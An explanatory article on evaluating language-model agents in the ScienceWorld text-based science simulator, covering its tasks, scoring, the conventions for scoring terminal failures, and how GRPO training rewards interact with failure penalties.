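# Evaluating language-model agents in text-based science simulators

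## ScienceWorld and how a text-based science simulator tests an agent

A text-based science simulator is a computer program that models a small physical world and presents it entirely in words. The user types a command such as "open cupboard", and the program computes the result and describes it briefly. Text adventure games such as Zork, from the late 1970s, work the same way. Researchers use this format to test language-model agents, which are programs that pass each description to a language model and send the model's reply back as the next command.

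In a text-based science simulator, the agent has to carry out the experiment. On a school exam, a student might earn full marks for writing that an ice cube on a stove melts. In the simulator, the agent must find ice and something hot, bring them together and wait, and it succeeds only if the simulated ice turns to water.

*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simulator of the same name, which covers experiments from an elementary-school science curriculum. By then the best systems correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions on standardised science exams. But a model might answer correctly only because it saw many similar questions in training, not because it can use what it has learned. *Evaluating agents for scientific discovery* (2026), an article from Ai2, the institute behind the benchmark, describes this as the gap between "book smarts"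 and "street smarts".

### One episode, from first command to last

An episode is one attempt at one concrete task. Wang and colleagues give a condensed example in which the agent must determine whether a metal fork conducts electricity. According to the task description, the fork is somewhere around the kitchen. To answer, the agent must first focus on the fork, then put it in the blue box if it conducts or the green box if it does not.

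The agent starts in a random room and walks to the kitchen. There it receives a list of what is in view, including a closed cupboard, a stove that is off, a thermometer reading 10 degrees Celsius, a bowl of fruit and three doors. The agent makes its first progress in the transcript by reaching the room that holds the fork. It then types "focus on metal fork", the simulator confirms this, and the score is 0.5 out of 1.

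Next the agent picks up the fork and goes to the workshop, where a table holds a battery, a switch, a red light bulb and wires of several colours. It builds the circuit one terminal at a time. One command joins the battery's cathode to an end of the orange wire, another joins an end of the fork to the cathode of the bulb, and the agent continues until the fork closes the loop. It then examines the bulb and reads that it is on. The working circuit brings the score to 0.7. The agent disconnects the fork and moves it to the blue box, which brings the score to 1.0 and ends the episode.

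The agent earned half of that score before it touched any electrical component. An agent that found the fork, focused on it and then wandered the house until it ran out of steps would also score at least 0.5. A middling average on this task type is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent can test conductivity.

### The simulated house

The fork episode takes place in a house with ten locations. *SwiftSage* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) lists them as an art studio, workshop, kitchen, living room, bedroom, bathroom, foundry, greenhouse, outdoor area and connecting hallway. The floor plan never changes, but the contents do. The living room may have a bookcase with three books in one run, and different books or no bookcase in the next. Wang and colleagues introduced this variation to discourage agents from memorising the house. They count up to 195 types of object, including 23 animals,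 11 plants, 25 substances and 13 electrical components. A red wire and a black wire count as the same type.

Agents act through 25 kinds of command. Four need no object ("look around"), 16 take one object ("open", "pick up", "eat") and five take two ("connect", "pour", "dunk"). With about 200 objects, the two-object commands allow 5 × 200 × 200 = 200,000 combinations at every step, and the one-object commands add 3,200. Most of these combinations are nonsense. The simulator can list the commands that would work at a given moment, but only some studies give their agents this list.

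Without that list, the agent must write something that the parser, the part of the program that reads commands, can match to an object in view. If the room contains two apples, "take apple" brings up a numbered list to choose from. A command that the parser cannot match changes nothing in the house. It still uses up a step in *PACE* (2026), a study of decision timing in agents, but the simulator did not count such commands in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

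Several simulation engines run behind the text:

- **Heat.** Every object has a temperature. Objects in the same container exchange heat at a rate that depends on their material, so a metal pot passes heat on faster than a ceramic one. A substance that passes its melting or boiling point changes state. One that passes its combustion point burns, and ends as ash unless the agent puts the fire out.
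- **Electricity.** Components have two terminals each and work in a single loop. Ordinary objects have two virtual terminals as well, which is why the agent could wire a fork into the circuit.
- **Chemistry.** Certain mixtures produce a new substance: salt and water make salt water, and two paints make a third colour.
- **Life.** Plants grow from seed to adult in stages and die if they lack water or soil. Bees carry pollen between flowers, and the offspring inherit dominant and recessive genes.
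- **Forces.** Blocks slide down inclined planes at a speed that depends on the angle and the surface, and the agent reads off how far down the block has got.

Wang and colleagues kept ScienceWorld's simulations at the level of an elementary-school textbook. Circuits have no resistance, and living things jump from one life stage to the next. An agent that succeeds has handled the textbook version of a phenomenon, without the measurement noise or errors in technique that occur in a real laboratory.

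ScienceWorld has 30 task types, each a kind of experiment such as melting a substance or testing conductivity. They fall into ten topics: changes of state, measurement, electrical circuits, classification, growing plants, chemistry, life spans, life stages, forces and Mendelian genetics. Each task type has many variations, which set the objects involved, the starting room and the contents of the house. Some variations also remove the obvious tool or material. Lin and colleagues mention cases where the stove is broken, so the agent has to look for another source of heat, and cases where there is no soil, so it has to dig some up outside with a shovel.

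The number of variations differs widely between task types. Ecosyste.ms' *ScienceWorld* page, which copies the simulator's documentation, lists 10 for identifying the life stages of an animal and 1,386 for comparing the friction of named surfaces. The counts for all 30 task types add up to 7,207. An average over all variations would largely reflect friction and conductivity experiments, whereas an average over task types weights each type equally.

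### What the agent can and cannot see

The agent can see only a small part of the house at any moment, a condition called partial observability. The program stores the complete state of the world but describes only the room the agent is in. Objects inside a closed fridge do not appear in that description until the agent opens the fridge. Lin and colleagues divide the feedback after each command into four parts: the direct result of the command, a description of the current room, a list of what the agent is carrying, and the score.

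In one transcript from a dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, the agent's task is to boil ice. It begins in the workshop, carrying an orange, with no ice in view. It tries to open the door to the hallway, which is already open, and goes through. It does the same at the kitchen door. The kitchen has a stove, an oven and a thermometer, along with a closed cupboard, freezer and fridge. The agent takes the thermometer, opens the cupboard and, with its ninth command, picks up a metal pot, still without having seen any ice.

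Other starting points reveal even less. In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), the agent's demonstration example opens in a hallway with a picture and four closed doors. In an example from *Multi²* (2026), a study of agents organised in a hierarchy, the agent has to light a green bulb, and again it finds the relevant facts only by moving around and handling things. Much of an episode is therefore spent searching. An agent can fail a physics task because it never opened the freezer, and its score alone will not distinguish that from a failure to understand how ice boils.

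### How the score is built

Wang and colleagues gave each task type a small number of required goals. For melting, the agent must focus on the right substance, and that substance must then change from solid to liquid. These goals don't specify a method, so the agent can melt ice on a stove, over a campfire or by leaving it on the kitchen counter long enough.

They also added between 2 and 15 optional subgoals per task type, such as turning on the stove or warming the substance by 10 degrees Celsius. These are mainly there to help agents learn, since an agent that earned nothing until the ice had melted would get little feedback on its earlier actions. Each goal or subgoal the agent meets adds to its score, which the simulator normalises so that complete success is worth the same however many subgoals a task type has. Wang and colleagues report scores between 0 and 1, and many later studies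 multiply them by 100. A mistake that makes the task impossible to complete can instead drop the score to -100, which is why returns run from -100 to 100 in Liu and colleagues' *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026).

The optional subgoals follow what the designers call canonical solutions, so a partial score depends on the route an agent takes, though a full score does not. For example, an agent that builds a campfire to melt ice misses the points for turning on the stove. If it runs out of steps just before the ice melts, it scores lower than an agent that got equally far using the stove.

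Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) were dissatisfied with how ScienceWorld distributes points, so they wrote their own subgoals for *AgentBoard*, a collection of agent benchmarks that includes ScienceWorld. Their subgoals are worth equal points, are spread evenly through the task and include observations that the agent needs to make. To ensure that every subgoal was necessary, they also had to restrict the tools and rooms in the task description, which changes the task. Scores under their scheme and the original one are not interchangeable. Even with evenly spread points, GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, made 78.3% progress on average but completed only 50.4% of the tasks.

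The command "focus on X" has no counterpart in a real laboratory. It has no physical effect on X, and the agent uses it only to state which object it means. Wang and colleagues included it because they wanted agents to accomplish a task intentionally. Ice left on a counter melts by itself, so without such a declaration the program could not distinguish an agent that set out to melt the ice from one that was just in the house when it melted.

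In some task types, the focus action also serves as the agent's answer. A task list on Hugging Face includes a life-span experiment in which the agent goes outside, where the animals are, and focuses on the one that lives longest. The right choice is a giant tortoise egg in one variation and a crocodile egg in another. Focusing on the wrong object in such a task is a wrong answer and can end the episode immediately.

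### Changing the world or choosing a box

Task types differ in what the program checks at the end. In the first group, which includes melting, growing a fruit and mixing paint, the agent has to bring about a change. The program then checks the result, such as whether the cup contains orange paint. This result is hard to reach by luck because it requires a chain of correct actions.

Wang and colleagues call the other group forced-choice tasks. In these, the agent has to draw a conclusion and report it by choosing a box. The metal fork task is one example, and measuring a melting point is another. The melting point task gives a threshold, say 50 degrees Celsius, and the agent focuses on one box if the substance melts above it and on the other if it melts below. The evaluator doesn't have to interpret free text, but with two boxes, an agent that skips the experiment still has roughly an even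 chance of picking the right one, provided both answers are equally common. To find out whether an agent carried out the experiment, an evaluator has to look at its commands as well as its final score.

Besides guessing, a language model can use what it has read about metal to put the fork in the blue box without visiting the workshop. Several task types therefore exist in two forms. In one the substance is named, and in the other it has a label like "unknown substance B" and randomly generated properties, so the agent has to build the circuit or guess. Tasks on melting points, the friction of surfaces and genetics are paired in the same way. In the genetics tasks, the named plant is the pea from Mendel's experiments, and the unnamed one has invented traits.

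Comparing the two scores in a pair gives information that neither score gives alone. An agent that does well on named substances but badly on unknown ones is probably looking up answers, while one that does equally well on both is probably experimenting. An agent can also do equally badly on both, as happened in 2022.

### The first results

Wang and colleagues tested five agents on variations held out of training. Three learned through reinforcement learning, using trial and error with the score as a reward. The other two learned by imitating transcripts of expert solutions, and both started from Macaw, a language model already trained to answer science questions.

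| Agent | How it chooses a command | Parameters | List of valid commands at test time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRRN | Rates the commands on the list | 1.5 million | Yes | 0.17 |
| KG-A2C | Fills command templates with objects it has observed | 5.5 million | No | 0.11 |
| CALM | Picks from a shortlist written by the language model GPT-2 | 131 million | No | 0.05 |
| Behaviour cloning | Imitates expert transcripts | 11 billion | Yes | 0.08 |
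| Text Decision Transformer | Imitates expert transcripts, given the reward still to come | 11 billion | Yes | 0.08 |

These figures are historical, and leading models had reached the low 80s out of 100 by 2025. Ai2 now summarises the early results by saying that models with an "A" on the science exam failed more than 90% of ScienceWorld. The imitation models' average score of 0.08 fits that summary, but it includes partial credit, so the share of tasks they completed could have been even lower.

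The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The best agent, DRRN, scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on the four change-of-state task types, including melting ice. It scored 0.56 on finding a non-living thing and putting it in a box, but an agent choosing at random from the valid commands scored 0.63, so DRRN's score is not a sign of competence. Rooms are full of non-living things, so a random command has a fair chance of focusing on one, and that step seems to earn most of the points. Wang and colleagues observed that the trained agents quickly learned most of this task and then struggled to move the object to the box.

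On the paired tasks, no agent's scores suggested that it was looking up answers. DRRN scored 0.07 on the conductivity of named substances and 0.20 on that of unknown ones, the reverse of what retrieval would predict. On each of the other three pairs, its two scores were within 0.02 of each other. The imitation models had been trained on thousands of science questions, but they did barely better on the conductivity task when the substance was named. According to Wang and colleagues, the agents had so much trouble with everyday skills, such as getting around the house, that they never reached the point where knowing about metals could have helped.

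The contrast in size drew the most attention. An agent with 1.5 million parameters, trained by interaction, beat models with 11 billion that had learned from text and demonstrations, and the paper's abstract presents this as evidence that agents need to learn in interactive environments. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper's estimate of computing costs implies that a separate DRRN was trained for each task type, while the imitation models learned from demonstrations of all of them. The paper also reports, in an appendix, results for imitation models with 770 million parameters. Behaviour cloning at that size, again starting from Macaw, averaged 0.17, level with DRRN and about twice the score of the 11-billion-parameter version.

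Imitation could therefore match interaction, at least at one model size, but it is unclear why the larger model did worse. Wang and colleagues considered whether bigger models perform worse on ScienceWorld, but called their results only suggestive. Because the large models were so expensive to train and run, the team could not rule out that the difference came from hyperparameters, the training settings chosen in advance, and left that check to future work.

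## How failures enter the score

An unsuccessful episode can end in two ways. The agent may run out of steps, in which case it usually keeps its partial score. Or it may make a mistake that rules out a valid solution, and the simulator ends the episode at once. This second outcome is a terminal failure. Researchers disagree about how to score terminal failures, and the scores they give the same episode can differ by more than 100 points.

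### What a failed episode looks like

Wang and colleagues ended each training episode at success, at failure or after 100 steps. Their scores, from 0 to 1, are compatible with the returns in *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization*, which sum an episode's rewards and range from -100 to 100. Only the positive half of that range measures progress, and -100 marks a failed episode.

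The scores that Liu and colleagues print next to their agent's notes fit this reading, since none falls between -100 and 0. The scores are 0, 7, 13, 27, 33, 83 and -100 for powering a light bulb, and 0, 10, 30, 40, 80 and -100 for mixing green paint.

Lin and colleagues define the reward for a command as the resulting change in score. Failure sets the score to -100, so an agent that fails with 0 points loses 100, and one that fails with 83 points loses 183. Both finish with a return of -100, so the return doesn't reflect how far either agent got.

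The best-documented way to fail is to use the focus action on the wrong object. Without a penalty for this, an agent looking for the longest-lived animal could focus on every animal in turn until its score went up. In their prompt, Liu and colleagues list the objects their agent may focus on and tell it not to focus on anything else.

An agent can lose an episode with a single command. In one example, it has to turn on a red light bulb, and the task description tells it to focus on the bulb first and then build a circuit. From the hallway, the agent can see a picture and an open door to the workshop, but no bulb. It follows the instructions in order and types "focus on red bulb", and the task fails with a score of -100. In a second run, the prompt includes a note from an earlier attempt in which the agent focused on the bulb in the hallway, could not find it and ended with -100, and this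 time the agent goes to the workshop.

It is unclear why the first command made the task fail. The agent named the right object, and a command that names something out of view normally has no effect. It is just as unclear why the task fails in a companion example, where the agent, again in the hallway, tries to pour yellow paint from a cup into a bowl when it can see neither. Another note from the same paint task describes an agent that repeatedly tried to pour paint without success and still finished with 40 points, so an impossible pour can't by itself make the task fail. Other notes pair a score of -100 with commands as harmless as "go to kitchen" and "open door to art studio".

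The printed examples may leave out commands that came between the one shown and the failure, or the software connecting the model to the simulator may treat some invalid commands as fatal. Either way, the examples are not a reliable list of fatal actions. An evaluator who needs one should log the command immediately before every drop to -100 and sort those commands by task type.

### Five failure conventions

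A failure convention is the rule a study uses to turn a terminal failure into a number. Liu and colleagues keep the score of -100 for a terminal failure, so one failure cancels out one complete success. An agent that solves half of its episodes and fails the other half averages 0, the same as an agent that does nothing.

Another option is to count a failed task as 0. Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, a study of when a language model should stop reasoning and act. They ran an agent on 90 ScienceWorld test variations, with up to 50 commands each, and found that it could skip up to 85% of its usual reasoning without its average score falling below the original level.

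Because a failure scores 0, a failing agent loses only the partial credit it had earned. Less reasoning could therefore have led the agent to take more risks without lowering its average score, provided that some of those extra risks led to higher scores. Counting the failures at each level of reasoning could rule this out in a way that the average score can't.

Under a more generous convention, the agent keeps the last score it had before it failed. Lin and colleagues may have used it. They describe a score that runs from 0 to 100, and they report averages on 30 task types for each of four agents built on GPT-4. None of these 120 averages is negative, although one is as low as 0.37. If failures had been scored as -100, agents this weak would almost certainly have averaged below zero on some task type. The published averages are consistent with keeping the agent's last score, but also with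 counting a failure as 0.

An evaluation can also record the highest score the agent reached at any point. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.common.workflows.envs.sciworld.sciworld_workflow* does this in Trinity-RFT, a library for training language models through reinforcement learning. The program adds the reward from each command to a running total. It tracks the highest total so far, with an initial maximum of 0, and divides that maximum by 100 at the end.

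Suppose an agent reaches 30 points and then fails. The failure gives a reward of -130, which lowers the running total to -100, but the program still records 0.30. The highest score and the last score before failure are the same as long as the score never falls for any other reason.

This average does not show failures separately, but the ModelScope program stores enough information to identify them. It records whether the simulator ended the episode, and it stops the agent after 30 commands, before the limit of 100 that it sets in the simulator. If the simulator ended an episode with a recorded score below 1.0, the episode must therefore be a terminal failure and not a timeout.

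The strictest convention gives no partial credit. *State2State* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 for a score of 100 and 0 for any other score, and reports the share of tasks solved. In that paper, "failed" can also mean that the agent ran out of steps, so the share of unsolved tasks can't be treated as the rate of terminal failures.

A success rate is also a poor guide to the average score under another convention. In the tests by Lei and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 49% of ScienceWorld tasks. With terminal failures scored at -100, its average would be -2 if the other 51% were all terminal failures, but close to 100 if they were all near misses.

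Repeated attempts can hide failures under any of these conventions. Lin and colleagues tested several agents, including Reflexion, which writes notes on a failed attempt and then tries again. It got up to four rounds, while the other agents got one. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, especially on multiple-choice tasks. If an agent must choose between two boxes and learns its first choice was wrong, it needs just one more attempt. They also point out that in the real world, an agent may be unable to undo its actions in a failed trial. If a study allows retries, its failure rate should include the first attempts.

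### How the convention can change the ranking

Two hypothetical agents each play ten episodes. Agent A solves four, runs out of steps in two with a score of 40, and reaches 30 in the remaining four before failing. Agent B solves two and runs out of steps in eight, each time with a score of 40. B never fails, so its average is (2 × 100 + 8 × 40) / 10 = 52 however failures are scored. A's average depends on the score it gets for its four failures.

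| How the study records a failure | Who records it this way | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As -100 | Liu and colleagues | 8 | 52 |
| As 0 | Ni and colleagues | 48 | 52 |
| As the last score before failure | Possibly Lin and colleagues | 60 | 52 |
| As the highest score reached | ModelScope | 60 | 52 |
| As "not solved", like a timeout | Lei and colleagues | 40% solved | 20% solved |

B wins under the first two conventions and A wins under the other three. The agents have done exactly the same things in every row. The tipping point is a value of 10 for each failure, since A's average is then (400 + 80 + 40) / 10 = 52. Anyone who thinks a failed episode is worth less than 10 points should prefer B's record, and anyone who thinks it is worth more should prefer A's. (With only ten episodes each, chance alone could also reverse the order.)

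These conventions suit different questions. Averaging with failures scored as -100 is useful when an irreversible mistake would be about as bad as a success would be good, for example when the agent has only one sample. The choice of -100 is still a judgement about how bad a failure is, and -50 or -500 might fit a particular laboratory better.

Counting failures as 0 measures how much valid progress an agent has made by the end of an episode. This makes sense if a ruined experiment is worthless but does no further harm. The last score before failure and the highest score both measure how far the agent got regardless of how the episode ended, which helps a developer find where the agent gets stuck. The success rate is the right measure for someone who can use only a finished experiment.

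The conventions also differ in how they treat guessing. Suppose an agent has 40 points and cannot work out which of two boxes is the right one. It finishes with 40 if it does nothing, while picking a box at random gives it an even chance of ending with 100 or with a terminal failure.

Suppose an agent with a score of 40 can either stop or make a guess that has an even chance of completing the task, which scores 100, or failing it. If a failure scores -100, the guess averages 0, so the agent does better to stop. If a failure scores 0, the guess averages 50, and if a failure keeps the last score, it averages 70. If only full completion counts, stopping scores 0 and the guess succeeds half the time.

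In general, an agent with 40 points should answer only if it is more than 70% sure when a failure counts as -100, and more than 40% sure when it counts as 0. Under the other conventions, it should answer however unsure it is. An agent that commits only when it has good evidence will thus look better under the -100 convention than under any of the others. An agent that guesses freely will look better in a table of success rates. (If the same numbers serve as training rewards, they can also push an agent towards one habit or the other.)

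### What the averages of Liu and colleagues reveal about failures

Liu and colleagues compare five agents on 18 task types, all based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One is the model without further training. Reflexion adds written notes on earlier attempts to the model's prompt without changing its parameters. Retrospex learns from recorded episodes. It first imitates them, then chooses among candidate commands using an estimate of each one's long-term value. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) trains the model on its own attempts by rating each one against other attempts at the same task.

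The fifth agent uses EMPO², the method the paper introduces. It extends GRPO with a memory of notes the model writes for itself. Some of the training teaches the model to take the same actions without seeing the notes. In the main comparison, the agent has no memory at test time.

The paper's main comparison gives average returns, but no success or failure rates. The averages still contain some information about failures. Let f be the share of episodes that end in terminal failure, and m the average score of all the other episodes. If every failure counts as exactly -100, then

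average = (1 − f) × m − 100 × f.

The value of m must lie between 0 and 100, because episodes without a terminal failure can't score outside that range. These limits determine the lowest and highest failure rates that could have produced a given average. The highest rate comes from m = 100. The lowest comes from m = 0 if the average is below zero, and is 0% if the average is above zero. If failures counted as 0, each failed episode would contribute 100 points more, so the two rates also give the range in which the average would then lie.

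| Agent | Published average | Possible share of terminal failures | Possible average with failures at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | -61.3 | 61% to 81% | 0 to 19 |
| Reflexion | 17.1 | 0% to 41% | 17 to 59 |
| Retrospex | 33.8 | 0% to 33% | 34 to 67 |
| GRPO | 33.2 | 0% to 33% | 33 to 67 |
| EMPO² | 75.9 | 0% to 12% | 76 to 88 |

The first column of numbers comes from the paper, and the others are calculated from the formula. By this calculation, the untrained model ended at least 61% of its episodes in terminal failure. On the task of measuring the melting point of a known substance, it averaged -97.5, so the share was at least 97.5%. The model's main problem was that it kept taking actions that caused terminal failure, and we can't tell from the average whether it could have made progress if it had avoided them.

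An agent that did nothing but look around for 30 steps would average about 0 and beat the untrained model by 61 points. Reflexion's average is 78.4 points above the untrained model's, and an agent could gain 61.3 of those points just by not failing. The trained agents could gain the same points this way, so a large part of what they learned may have been to avoid certain commands, which is a real skill but a different one from knowing how to build a circuit.

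Retrospex and GRPO have almost the same average score, and Liu and colleagues describe their performance as comparable. But an average of about 33 could come from an agent that never fails but usually stalls a third of the way through, or from one that solves two thirds of its episodes and fails the rest. A developer would fix these two agents in different ways.

EMPO² averaged exactly 100 on seven of the 18 task types. The convention for scoring failures doesn't affect these averages, because an agent can average 100 only if it solves every episode. The seven task types cover finding animals, plants, living things and non-living things, and comparing life spans. All of them depend heavily on choosing the right object. GRPO's averages on the same seven range from 20.6 to 78.2.

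The -100 convention also makes it risky to compare these figures with older ones. On finding a non-living thing, the untrained Qwen model from 2024 averaged -35.9, while the random agent of 2022 scored 0.63 out of 1, or 63 on a 100-point scale. Part of this 99-point gap could be real, since the random agent chose from a list of valid commands. But the 2022 scale stops at 0, so the random agent's mistakes could not lower its average in the same way.

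### The claim of a 128.6% improvement

Liu and colleagues report in their abstract that EMPO² improves on GRPO by 128.6% on ScienceWorld. The arithmetic is correct, since 75.9 divided by 33.2 is 2.286. However, a ratio has a fixed meaning only if zero on the scale means none of the thing being measured. For example, the ratio of 20 to 10 degrees Celsius is 2, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees, a ratio of 1.36.

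ScienceWorld returns have the same problem. They run from -100 to 100, and shifting the scale to run from 0 to 200 would change nothing about the agents. Adding 100 to both averages gives 175.9 for EMPO² and 133.2 for GRPO, which makes EMPO²'s improvement over GRPO 32%.

Improvement can also be measured from the untrained model's average of -61.3. GRPO raised that average by 94.5 points, to 33.2, and EMPO² raised it by 137.2 points. According to the results section, EMPO² achieved "more than twice the performance improvement over GRPO", but readers will probably take "improvement" to mean the gain from training, which was 45% larger for EMPO² than for GRPO.

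The original zero has some merit as a baseline because it is the score of an agent that makes no progress and no fatal mistake. The 128.6% can then be read as comparing how far each method gets beyond doing nothing. But an agent that solves half its episodes and fails the other half also averages 0, and few people would say it has achieved nothing. The zero point depends on the chosen penalty for failure.

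Percentage improvements also become unstable when the lower average is close to zero. On the task type that involves using a thermometer, EMPO² averages 82.7 and GRPO 7.6, an improvement of 988%. Reflexion averages 0.9 on the same task type, so the improvement over it is more than 9,000%. The untrained model's overall average is negative, so the formula gives EMPO² an improvement of -224% over it, even though EMPO² scores 137 points higher.

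Changing the convention would also change the percentage improvement. If failures were scored as 0, GRPO's average could be anywhere from 33 to 67 and EMPO²'s anywhere from 76 to 88, as the table above shows. The improvement could therefore be anywhere from 14% to 165%. Calculating the exact figure requires the failure rates as well as the averages.

EMPO² is still the better method in this comparison. It leads by 42.7 points when failures score -100, and it would also lead if they scored 0, because its lowest possible average would be above GRPO's highest. The published averages don't establish which method had the higher success rate, though it would be surprising if it were GRPO. EMPO² must have solved at least 39% of its episodes, given its perfect record on seven of 18 task types, while GRPO can't have solved more than 67%.

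The abstract reports that EMPO² improved on GRPO by 128.6% on ScienceWorld and by 11.3% on WebShop, a simulated online shop in which agents search for and buy products. The first percentage is about 11 times the second, but the gains differ much less as shares of each scale's full range. On WebShop, the average score rose from 79.3 to 88.3 on a scale from 0 to 100, a gain of 9% of the range. The 42.7-point gain on ScienceWorld is 21% of its range, a little more than twice as much. This comparison is also imperfect, because GRPO had much less room for improvement on WebShop.

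### What to report instead

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by publishing three figures for each agent: the average score (stating how failures are scored), the success rate, and the terminal failure rate. Subtracting the two rates from 100% gives the share of episodes in which the agent ran out of steps. Of the two imaginary agents, A solves 40% of episodes and ends 40% in terminal failure, while B solves 20% and has no terminal failures. A researcher who can freely restart the simulator will probably choose A, while one about to connect the agent to real equipment may well choose B.

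Liu and colleagues already do part of this for WebShop by reporting a success rate beside each score. The untrained model scores 26.4 but completes only 7.8% of its purchases correctly, so most of its score is partial credit.

Reports should give differences between agents in points, along with the range of the scale. "42.7 points higher on a scale from -100 to 100" remains true if someone moves the zero, whereas a percentage difference would change. The difference in points still depends on how failures are scored. If failures score 0, the gap between EMPO² and GRPO could be anywhere from 9 to 55 points.

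The failure rate belongs beside the average because it lets a reader convert between scoring rules. If failures were scored as -100, adding one point to the average for every percentage point of failures gives the average with failures scored as 0. Agent A averages 8 and fails 40% of the time, so its converted average is 8 + 40 = 48. To count each failed episode at its last score before failure instead, the reader also needs the average of those last scores. For Agent A that average is 30, which adds 40% of 30, or 12 points, for a total of 60.

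All of these figures come from two entries in each episode's log: the last score before the episode ended, and whether it ended in success, terminal failure or a timeout. An evaluator who saves both can apply any convention later, but one who saves only the final average or only the highest score may have to run the agent again.

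## What sparse rewards and failure penalties do in training

Developers must decide how to score failures before training an agent, because the scores affect what it learns. Evaluators can rescore finished episodes under a different convention later if they have kept the logs. If each failure scores -100, training that maximises the return will push the agent to avoid fatal commands, whether or not it ever completes an experiment.

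### Why ScienceWorld is both dense and sparse

A dense reward gives the agent feedback at many points in a task, while a sparse reward comes rarely, often only at the end. How dense the reward is depends on what a study passes on to its agent. ScienceWorld's designers added optional subgoals so that agents would get early feedback, but *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats the reward as sparse and tells its baseline agent only whether it succeeded. The paper instead uses the simulator's partial credit to check how well other models recognise progress.

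Even the full score can be sparse in practice. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* describes an agent that tries to focus on a red light bulb from the hallway. With GRPO training, the agent repeats this mistake in later attempts, so its score stays flat. The simulator would give it points for wiring up a circuit, but it can't earn them without finding the bulb.

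The failure penalty makes the reward even sparser, because a terminal failure erases any points the agent earned. GRPO uses only an episode's total reward, which is the final score. Subgoals can therefore help GRPO only by giving different scores to attempts that avoid failure.

### How GRPO compares eight attempts

GRPO rates attempts at the same task against each other, and Liu and colleagues and Lei and colleagues both use groups of eight. Each attempt gets an advantage, which says how good it was by the standards of its group:

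advantage = (return − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The update makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A larger advantage changes the probabilities more, up to a limit on how far one update can shift the probability of an action. All the actions in an attempt share one advantage, so if an agent finds the workshop, picks up the right wire and then focuses on the wrong object, GRPO makes the good commands less likely along with the bad one.

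In a group of eight attempts, one might succeed with 100, one might idle at 0 until it runs out of steps, and six might fail with -100. The mean is (100 + 0 − 600) / 8 = -62.5, and the standard deviation is 69.6. The successful attempt gets an advantage of (100 + 62.5) / 69.6 = 2.33, and each failure gets -0.54. The idle attempt gets 0.90, so GRPO makes idling more likely.

| Group of eight attempts | Success | Idle attempt | Each failure |
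|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success, 1 idle, 6 failures at -100 | 2.33 | 0.90 | -0.54 |
| 1 success, 1 idle, 6 failures at 0 | 2.65 | -0.38 | -0.38 |
| 1 idle, 7 failures at -100 | none | 2.65 | -0.38 |
| 8 failures at -100 | none | none | 0 |

(These standard deviations divide by eight. Software that divides by seven gives slightly smaller advantages with the same signs.)

When failures score 0, an idle attempt scores the same as a failure, and GRPO discourages both. When failures score -100, an attempt that ends at 0 has a positive advantage whenever the group's mean is negative. If every other attempt ends in full success or terminal failure, the mean is negative whenever failures outnumber successes. In a group of eight, GRPO then favors idling unless at least four of the other seven attempts succeed. The untrained model that Liu and colleagues started from ended at least 61% of its episodes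 in terminal failure, so its training began well within the conditions that favor idling.

Rewarding an attempt for avoiding failure may be partly useful, because an agent that survives for 30 steps sees more of the house than one that fails on its first command, and it may come across the bulb. If one attempt in the group succeeds, it still gets a larger advantage than the idle attempt. But if none succeeds, the idle attempt gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a lone success among seven attempts at 0, so the update is as strong as if the agent had solved the task.

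This happens because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the returns. Dividing every return by 100, or adding 100 to each, leaves all the advantages unchanged. Rescaling returns from between -100 and 100 to between 0 and 1 therefore doesn't soften the failure penalty. To soften it, a developer has to change the relative spacing between the returns for failing, idling and succeeding.

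If all eight returns are equal, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Such groups are common. In *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models*, Deshpande (2026) trained agents for three text environments, including ScienceWorld, using a language model to imitate the environment's replies. The rewards were identical within 34.6% or 47.3% of the GRPO groups, depending on which model imitated the environment. Across nine combinations of agent and environment, success tended to improve more when a larger share of groups had differing rewards.

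### Shrinking the penalty

Deshpande also clamped the rewards to between -0.2 and 1. Full success gets 1, and focusing on the wrong object gets -0.2. On the simulator's own scale, that penalty would be as large as the reward for success. An episode that ends without an answer gets -0.15, and milder negative scores become -0.1.

In the group with one success, one idle attempt and six failures, the clamped rewards give the success an advantage of 2.64, each failure -0.40 and the idle attempt -0.27, so GRPO now discourages idling. This depends on the penalty for not answering. If the idle attempt got a reward of 0 and failures still got -0.2, the idle attempt's advantage would be 0.06. In such a group, an idle attempt with a reward of 0 has a positive advantage whenever the penalty for failure is more than a sixth of the reward for success.

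Clamping can't help a group in which no attempt succeeds. In a group of one idle attempt and seven failures, the idle attempt still gets an advantage of 2.65, even though its reward after clamping is only 0.05 higher than the others'.

The clamp also weakens the incentive to be cautious. If success adds 100 points and failure subtracts 100, an agent with no points choosing between answering and idling should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. Under Deshpande's rewards, answering is better on average if the agent is more than about 4% sure. That encourages guessing on the tasks where the agent picks one of two boxes, and guessing would be a bad habit in a laboratory with only one sample.

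Deshpande reports large gains in task success. For example, an agent built on Mistral-7B went from solving 3.3% of ScienceWorld tasks to 48.4%. But the main comparison is between imitated environments, not penalties, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the clamp.

### Rewarding only completion

The completion-only reward that Lei and colleagues used removes both the penalty and the partial credit. An idle attempt therefore earns the same reward as a failed one, and an attempt that reached 83 points earns no more than one that never left the first room.

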